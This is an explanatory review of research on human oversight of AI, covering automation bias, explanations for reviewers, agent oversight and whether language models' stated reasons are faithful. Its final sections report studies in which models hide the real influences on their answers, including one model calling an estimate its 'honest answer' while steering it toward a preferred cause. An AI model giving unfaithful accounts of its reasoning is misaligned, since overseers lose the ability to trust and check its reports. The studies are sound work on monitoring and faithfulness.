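The participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The warning and the grades did not cancel the AI's influence. But everyone in the AI groups saw some form of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations made the participants better at resisting the advice.

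Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to follow it too readily. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kinds of applicants they already preferred. The generic AI still shifted their choices enough to change which group lost out.

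The participants also had a reason to follow the discriminatory advice. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done on an earlier task, and the generic AI predicted those results with about 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair AI. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. To prevent discrimination, such people may have to act against what they think their employer wants. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

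### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is partly a mental shortcut, since accepting a recommendation takes one click and checking it properly means gathering evidence and forming a view. The recommendation also works as an anchor, a starting point that pulls later judgements towards it. An officer who opens the loan file and sees "14% risk, refuse" may look first for reasons to refuse, such as the card debt, and give less weight to the clean repayment record. Without the recommendation, the officer might have noticed the repayment record first.

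The habit gets stronger when errors are rare. Suppose a proper check takes five minutes and always finds any error. If one output in ten is wrong, the reviewer finds an error after 50 minutes of work on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, it takes more than 80 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work, and until then every check makes checking seem unnecessary.

Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to show how this affects a reviewer's incentives. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer and a careful check takes effort worth C, so the reviewer checks only when the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C. Suppose C is 0.1. If the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong about each file, the reviewer checks them all and gets them all right. If a better AI reduces that chance to 5%, the reviewer stops checking and 5% of the decisions are wrong. The model assumes that a check always reveals the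 right answer, which is too generous to the radiologists and doctors above, but its point about effort does not depend on that assumption.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose work is summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, find that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI carefully rises sharply as its errors become rarer. An organisation might then sensibly prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged, or let a very reliable one run alone and accept occasional failures. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions.

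Time pressure makes the shortcut more tempting. A loan officer who has to clear 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, too little to read three months of bank statements, let alone call an employer. Paying officers for accuracy will do little if their managers count only finished files.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need over time. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies before and after their clinics began using AI routinely. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods, but the result fits an old worry about automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge, who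 wrote in 1983 about an "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared on the rare occasions when the system needs help.

### Laws that require a reviewer

Many governments nevertheless rely on human oversight to make algorithms acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which can make them worse than no safeguard. Officials who believe that a reviewer will catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. When it fails, the agency and its vendor can blame the reviewer.

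Green wants institutions to bear the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. For a benefits office, the evidence could include a trial in which caseworkers review files with known errors, to measure how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change.

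The experiments support Green's demand for evidence more strongly than they support a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Very experienced readers ignored the false alarms in the aneurysm study, and participants in the heart-sound study did better than the AI when it was right only 50% or 60% of the time. Reviewers can catch errors under some conditions, but a policy that simply requires "human oversight" does not ensure that those conditions exist.

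### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents make the reviewer's job harder. An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running code or making payments. A loan officer reviews one recommendation at a time, but someone overseeing an agent may have to follow its plan, the tools it uses and the results of each step, often while using it to do their own work.

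Even a reliable agent can make a mistake somewhere in a long task. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there is a 63% chance of at least one error. A reviewer who catches half of the errors as they happen reduces the chance of an uncaught error to 39%. Wrongly stopping a correct step may cause only a short delay, so in that respect the conditions for useful review are easier to meet than in the loan case. But at 30 seconds a step, the review takes 50 minutes, while the agent may need only a few minutes to do the task.

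Mitchell and colleagues argue that people develop "approval fatigue", in which they keep approving an agent's requests but stop paying close attention to them. Checking only the finished work would save time, but by then the agent may have deleted a file or sent private data to someone. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced software developers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

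The problem grows when several agents work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can properly review. An organisation can pass that point without noticing, because reviewers keep approving the agents' work and nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

These arguments rest on less direct evidence than the findings about radiologists and recruiters. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues applies decades of research on automation to a newer technology. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks, which may not resemble people's actual work with agents. Still, catch rates seem unlikely to be higher when people have much more to check and less time to check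 it.

Careless approval could also affect later versions of the agent, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight can feed back into that training. If a tired user approves a faulty step and the developer treats the approval as a sign of good work, the next model may learn to make the same mistake.

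## The argument that reviewers need explanations, and the experiments that test it

Many of the reviewers who missed errors in those experiments had seen only the AI's answer. People who defend explanations think this is part of the problem, because a reviewer who knows the reasons for an answer can check them against their own knowledge.

Suppose the loan applicant's latest bank statement shows that she has just paid off both credit cards. An officer who sees only "14% risk, refuse" can't tell whether this matters, because the model may have given card debt little weight. The feature scores would show that card debt added 5 points to the estimate. Without those points her risk would be about 9%, below the bank's limit of 10%, so the officer would have a specific reason to override the refusal.

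The scores could also keep the officer from overriding too readily. Suppose the officer phones the employer instead and learns that the new job is permanent. Taking away the 2 points the new job added leaves a risk of 12%, which is still above the limit. An officer who had not seen the scores might have approved the loan because of the phone call.

The argument has the same steps in other settings. An explanation gives the reasons for an output, and the reviewer compares them with the file and their own knowledge. If a reason is false, out of date or irrelevant, and the output depended on it, the reviewer overrides the output. If people use explanations this way, the catch rate should rise and the false override rate may fall.

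An explanation can't guarantee any of this by itself. The officer has to know something relevant and compare it with the stated grounds. The explanation also has to be faithful, or the officer will be checking grounds that the model did not use.

### Persuasion, the rival prediction

A reason can also make a wrong answer more convincing. "Heavy card debt and a short time in her job make repayment uncertain" sounds sensible whether or not the applicant would repay. An officer with a vague doubt about the refusal might read that sentence and dismiss the doubt. If explanations mostly work like this, people will follow both correct and wrong outputs more often.

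| If explanations mainly… | Reviewers override correct outputs | Reviewers catch wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| help people check | less often | more often |
| persuade people | less often | less often |

Average accuracy can't distinguish between these predictions, because it can rise in either case. When an AI is right most of the time, a reviewer who agrees with it more often will also be right more often. Researchers therefore have to report separately how people responded when the AI was wrong. They also need a group that saw the same outputs without explanations, since a comparison with people working alone mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of seeing the AI's answer.

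### What earlier experiments found

Early experiments gave the persuasion view considerable support. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations in tasks where a person and an AI together had a reasonable chance of doing better than the AI alone. They found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Bansal and colleagues also found that people did worse when they saw the AI's answer and rationale before trying the problem themselves. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2021 experiment, in which people with SHAP or LIME scores were less accurate than people who had only the raw data.

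In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues at Stanford offered a reason for such results. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If working through an explanation takes as much effort as solving the problem, people will often skip it and accept the answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that changing the effort or the benefit could reduce the number of wrong answers that people accept, and that explanations that made checking easy did so. A busy loan officer might get no help from a list of 30 feature scores, but could check an applicant's card debt in seconds with a link to the line of the bank statement that shows it.

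Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, summarise a 2022 meta-analysis which found that explanations based on features or rules often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did. They cite one of the exceptions, an experiment at an art festival in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

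Most of this work concerned scores, charts and rules, which many people find hard to read. Language models can now give reasons in clear prose, which might help reviewers check an output but might also make a wrong output more persuasive.

### Fluent reasons and compliance

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how written reasons affect real decisions. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In a competition on health equity, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries were good enough to advance to the next round.

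The experiment had three conditions. Evaluators worked without AI, saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of these conditions and compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an expert panel.

The newest version of the study found that the AI's recommendations improved evaluators' decisions when given alone but not when given with rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the rationales made people more likely to follow the AI and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, but that version also found that adding rationales did not improve on the recommendations alone.

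Most of the deference came from the recommendation itself. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI in both groups that saw its advice, compared with 54% among people who had not seen it. The rationales mattered mainly when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Evaluators who read reasons to reject an entry were especially likely to reject it, and they rejected more entries that the expert panel would have kept.

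They also let through fewer entries that the panel would have rejected. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. Competition organizers may prefer to let a few weak ideas through, because they will probably never look again at a promising one they reject in the first round. A bank that screens payments for fraud may be happy for its staff to be more suspicious. For the first kind of task, *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on how people select new ideas, suggests that the cleanest choice is to withhold rationales altogether.

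Nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded, so a "wrong" recommendation in this experiment is one that the expert panel disagreed with, and experts can be wrong about new ideas. The rationales were GPT-4's attempts to justify its recommendations. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier version of the paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, points out that they did not reveal the model's inner workings. The result is therefore evidence against fluent justifications in quick screening, but it doesn't show that feature scores or counterfactuals would have had the same effect.

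Marusich and colleagues used tasks with known answers, asking 320 people recruited online to predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

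None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis indicated that much of the increase with explanations came from cases where the AI was wrong, which would explain why following a mostly correct AI more often did not make people more accurate. People followed these wrong predictions even though the software told them after every decision whether they had been right.

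People followed the extremely persuasive explanations less than the neutral ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. A reasonable-sounding explanation may therefore be a greater risk to oversight than an obviously exaggerated one.

Lukassen and colleagues found something similar in a task about forecasting a household's electricity use, but they used language models in place of human readers. Written explanations raised the language models' stated confidence without making them more accurate. A control test with uninformative text indicated that the presence of text mattered more than its content. When the researchers fed the forecasting model abnormal data, the explanations also made the language models worse at recognising that the forecasts were unreliable. Language models may respond to text differently from people, so these results are weak evidence about loan officers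 or doctors, but they are a reason to run the same tests on human reviewers.

### Better on average, worse at catching errors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Nature Medicine*, is the clearest example of accuracy and error-catching moving in opposite directions. In the study, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the images so that, for every participant, the AI was right on ten and wrong on two.

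All the participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw a heat map, a third also saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and a fourth also read an explanation from a language model. The table shows how much each kind of help changed the participants' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working unaided.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
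|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest overall gain and the largest loss on the images that the AI got wrong. The two fit together because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong:

written explanation: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = +7.7 points

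prediction only: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12 = +4.7 points

(The reported figure of +4.8 differs slightly because of rounding.)

There were only two possible answers, so a participant who was right when the AI was wrong had caught its error. For every 100 wrong predictions, people with written explanations gave about 21 fewer correct answers than they would have on their own, and people who saw only the prediction gave about 15 fewer. The explanations made people worse at catching the AI's errors, although they improved diagnostic accuracy on average.

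When the AI was wrong, written explanations did significantly more harm than the prediction alone, but the four groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

If the same effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, reviewers would be more accurate on average with written explanations than with the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Most tools that reach the public will be more accurate than that. An organisation that looks only at average accuracy will therefore tend to conclude that explanations help its reviewers, even if the reviewers are catching fewer of the AI's errors.

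Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanations prevented almost four errors for each one they added. They would do more harm than good only if the added errors were about four times as serious as the prevented ones. A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary trip to the doctor, so it matters which kind of error the explanations add.

In one case, the AI wrongly classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and the language model's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a dermatologist might have known how much is normal in a mole of this kind. Someone without that training could be misled, because they could look at the photograph, see that the halves did not quite match and feel that they had checked the AI's reasoning.

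People generally had trouble judging the explanations. When the AI was right, they trusted the written explanations more than the heat maps and similar images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might have done less harm.

An experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that participants caught 16.2% of a model's errors after reading a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when they saw the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. The researchers first called this a "Persuasion Paradox", but dropped the phrase when they revised the paper, because the differences between the four kinds of support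 they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). In the revised version, they conclude that no single kind of support works best for every task.

### Do doctors use explanations better?

The people in Xu and colleagues' first experiment had no medical training, unlike the officer in the loan argument, who knows how to judge a loan. A second experiment by the same researchers involved 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in each of 12 photographs of skin conditions and could give up to three answers. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

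The task was very hard, and without AI the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised that by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very few correct answers to abandon, so bad advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much. A physician could also notice a problem with the AI's wrong diagnosis, reject it, and still give a different wrong one.

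A comparison with 320 medical students better supports the idea that expertise helps, because the students did the same task as the physicians. More of the students than the physicians got answers right only when the AI did. But the share of physicians who showed this pattern rose when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and it rose most, by 19 points, among those given written explanations.

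The explanations did not make the physicians more accurate either. Written explanations produced the smallest gain of the four formats, about 8 points less than the prediction alone, although the difference could be due to chance. They did bring the physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy. This could help oversight even if it doesn't improve the first diagnosis, because doctors who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask a colleague or order a test.

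The result that most favors explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case. One group worked alone. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought that led to a single diagnosis.

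Radiologists who read the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's mistakes. The argument for informed review predicts this, but the detailed results give it only limited support.

| GPT-4's advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
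|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |

(Where there are two figures, they separate cases in which the accompanying explanation was correct from cases in which it was not.)

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with a chain of thought and in 15 when it gave only an answer. If radiologists accept nine out of ten correct diagnoses, one more correct diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by as much as 4.5 points, which is a large part of the 7.2-point advantage.

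The radiologists were also no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they could read the reasoning, although the argument predicts that they would be. They followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses, about the same as when they saw only the answers. The chain of thought seems to have helped mainly by giving radiologists more correct diagnoses and making them more willing to accept those, which benefits patients.

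Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of better answers. In the cases where the correctness of GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation was the same in all three formats, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the bare answer, a difference that was no longer significant. The percentages suggest that only eight of the 20 cases met this condition, too few to rule out a useful effect. A separate analysis that used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the chain of thought.

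The list of five did much worse, although it was about as long as the chain of thought. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it at least 63% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options seems complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it. A chain of thought follows one line of reasoning, and a doctor who sees a weak step in it can still consider other diagnoses. If so, the format of an explanation may matter more than its length, and we can learn little about one format from experiments on another.

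GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including the one given the best format. That group did better than unaided radiologists, but would have done better still by accepting every diagnosis the AI gave.

### Reasons that reviewers would rather not see

An explanation can only help a reviewer who reads it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of who would default. Some explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even when following it would have been more profitable.

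Chan's result is good evidence that an explanation can help a reviewer notice a kind of fault that a risk score does not show. It also shows that explanations can be useful in a way that accuracy figures would not measure.

However, when their bonuses depended on repayment, the participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. This tendency faded when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. The participants therefore seem to have been avoiding information that might have forced them to choose between their bonus and treating the applicants fairly.

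A bank could create the same problem by accident. If it pays officers according to how many of their loans default and puts the explanation behind a button, some officers may learn not to press it. The bank could then tell a regulator that every decision came with an explanation, though the officers had read very few.

In a further experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations for reasons unrelated to bad motives, even when the explanations complemented what they already knew and made their decisions more accurate. The loan case shows how this can happen. An officer who knows that the applicant has paid off her cards will find the explanation useful if card debt pushed her over the limit, and useless if it hardly counted. To see why the explanation is worth reading, the officer has to think through both possibilities before reading it, which Chan's participants tended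 not to do.

This further experiment also provides some of the best evidence for informed review. Explanations improved decisions when people had their own information to check them against. Many other experiments give participants only the file or photograph that the AI has, so they leave out much of what a good reviewer could contribute. Participants with only a photograph can look for the features that the explanation mentions, but they have no outside information, such as a bank statement or a phone call, that could prove the explanation wrong.

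### When explanations are most likely to help

Knowledge of the subject makes it easier to recognise a bad reason. The medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, and when the AI was wrong, lay people did worst with written explanations. Lane and colleagues, by contrast, found in the earlier version of their study that rationales had similar effects on 72 experts and 156 other evaluators. But they counted anyone who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it as an expert. Such people would know the competition well, but not all of them would know much about medicine.

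Explanations are also more useful when the reviewer can check what they claim, since it is easier to discover that a stated fact is false than to refute an opinion. Lane and colleagues separated objective criteria, which concern facts, from subjective ones, which call for opinion. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Evaluators who clicked around more when the AI failed an entry on objective grounds were also more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale. This does not prove that the rationale caused them to check, since people who already had doubts may have clicked more.

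A loan officer can check "she owes £4,000 on two cards" against the bank statement. No document would settle whether "her finances look fragile", and an officer who reads the file with that phrase in mind will probably find something to support it. Whether a claim can be checked also depends partly on who is reading it. The skin-image explanations named features that people could look for, but a lay person had no standard for deciding how much irregularity in a mole was too much.

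Checking also takes time. Lane and Boussioux (2025) link their result to the heavy mental load of screening many entries quickly. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, most participants made 26 decisions and answered several questionnaires within 20 minutes, so they spent less than a minute on each decision. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit for their radiologists, who benefited more from explanations than the participants in either of those experiments. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied the time available. The argument that reviewers need time rests mostly on the fact that a reviewer who has no time to check a reason can only believe it or ignore it.

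Longer explanations use up some of that time. The chains of thought in the radiology experiment averaged 189 words, three times the length of the bare answers. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes about 47 seconds. A loan officer with two minutes for each file would have little more than a minute left to check the reasons against the bank statement.

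## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

An officer who checks a model's stated reasons may still learn nothing about how the model reached its output. Even for a simple sum, an explanation can be plausible (it makes sense to the reader) without being faithful (it describes how the model got its answer).

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model does two calculations at once. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two calculations give 95.

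The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But the researchers found the same two-part process inside the model as before.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people have written, but those texts don't teach it how to add without writing anything down, so it develops its own method during training. Because it learns to explain and to answer in different ways, its explanation may not describe the method it used.

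The arithmetic in the reply is correct, but the reply misdescribes how the model got the answer. Someone who checks it will confirm that the answer is 95, but won't learn how the model adds or which sums it is likely to get wrong.

### Explanations from a second process

Post-hoc explanations carry a similar risk, because they too come from a different process than the output does. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* that such explanations cannot be completely right. If a simple explanation matched the original model in every case, the bank could use it in place of the model. If it matches in nine cases out of ten, the officer doesn't know whether it matches in the current one.

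An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about what causes them. Some American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a tool that used only those two inputs could produce scores that appear to depend on race. Such scores could still be unfair, but a court that wanted to correct them would need to know which inputs to change.

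Heat maps can mislead because they show which parts of a picture mattered to the network, but not how the network used them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two heat maps, one of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and another of the evidence that it is a flute. The maps look almost the same.

Rudin shows that a simple explanation can't reproduce the whole of a complex model. This doesn't quite establish her claim that "explanations must be wrong", because a statement about one applicant, such as "card debt added 5 points to this estimate", could still be true, and the bank can test it.

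### How to test an explanation

The usual test is to change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output and the explanation change. Suppose a model's written rationale attributes an applicant's estimated risk of 14% to her income, but the bank suspects her postcode. The bank runs the model again with a different postcode. If the estimate falls to 9%, the rationale left out a factor that affected it. The bank can also restore the original postcode and raise the income entered in the model to £60,000. If the estimate stays at 14%, the rationale named a cause that had no effect.

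The bank should compare the estimates, not just the recommendations, because a postcode could add 2 points to the risk without moving an applicant across the 10% limit. If a language model's answers vary between runs, the bank also has to run each version many times.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues adapted this test for chains of thought by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests the answer did not always depend on the written steps.

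*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether a model's stated reasoning helps predict its answers to similar questions, which is closer to what a loan officer needs. A second model sees the first model's answer, with or without the reasoning, and predicts how the first model will answer a slightly different version of the question. If the reasoning improves the predictions, it contains information about how the first model decides.

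*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. The tests can show that an explanation is wrong or incomplete, but they can't prove it right, because they cover only the changes that somebody thought of trying.

### Models that are their own explanation

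Rudin's solution is to stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two were about equally accurate. The three rules can be understood without a second method to explain them, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. The rules may still be unfair, and a defendant could well object to one that singles out young men, but the defendant can at least see the rule.

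A readable model also makes it easier to add outside information. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who reads the three rules can see the omission and allow for it. Simple models also need fewer entries, so clerical mistakes are less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

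Rudin discusses a possible law that would forbid organisations from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Even then, a regulator could see how much accuracy an organisation gains by using the opaque model.

Rudin's argument, like Caruana's additive models, suits data with meaningful columns, and even there readable models can be hard to build. Developers need to know the subject well, and finding the best short list of rules can take a great deal of computation. Large language models are much harder to replace with readable ones, because no short list of rules can turn an employer's letter and three months of bank statements into a written assessment. If a bank uses a language model for that work, the officer will probably have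 to rely on the reasons the model writes.

### How often language models leave out the real reason

To find out how often those reasons are faithful, researchers can plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and this time the model answers C. If its chain of thought argues for C from the chemistry alone, it has left out what probably changed the answer. The researchers then calculate

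faithfulness rate = cases where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to test two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a more detailed account is not necessarily a more faithful one. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

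Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The hints all pointed to wrong answers, and they changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Share of reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
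| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models were least likely to acknowledge the two hints that most resemble ordinary workplace influences. A loan file might contain a note that the bank refused the same applicant last year, or that a senior colleague has doubts about her. If such a note made the model more likely to refuse her, its reasoning might well cover only her income.

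These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier score, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Classifying the same 10,276 cases differently raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. The experiments show that models often omit a decisive influence from their stated reasons, but they don't give a rate a bank could apply to its own system.

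An officer who reads only a model's final answer may miss an influence that the chain of thought mentions. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Newer models

Hint tests reveal less about recent models, which often ignore the hints. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for influences from a model's own preferences. In one test, they asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The bet does not affect the number of spots, but most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause.

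In one example, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows the model starting at 54 million and revising the figure to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. At 48 million, the summary includes the words "that's my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". A reader who believed those words would have been misled, though the steady fall might have made them suspicious. A model from the Qwen family wrote openly that it should aim for the side that helped the good cause.

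In another of their tests, which is closer to a real decision, coding agents graded written answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and their reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had affected the scores. Betley and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which models assessing job candidates favoured women and black applicants without mentioning this in their reasoning.

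Betley and colleagues designed their tasks to reveal the biases they found, many of which were small. For most commercial models, they could read only summaries of the reasoning, though they checked some of Claude's full reasoning. But unfaithful reasoning also seems to occur without artificial prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard test questions with no planted hints, though less often in models trained to reason at length.

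The problem may be getting worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

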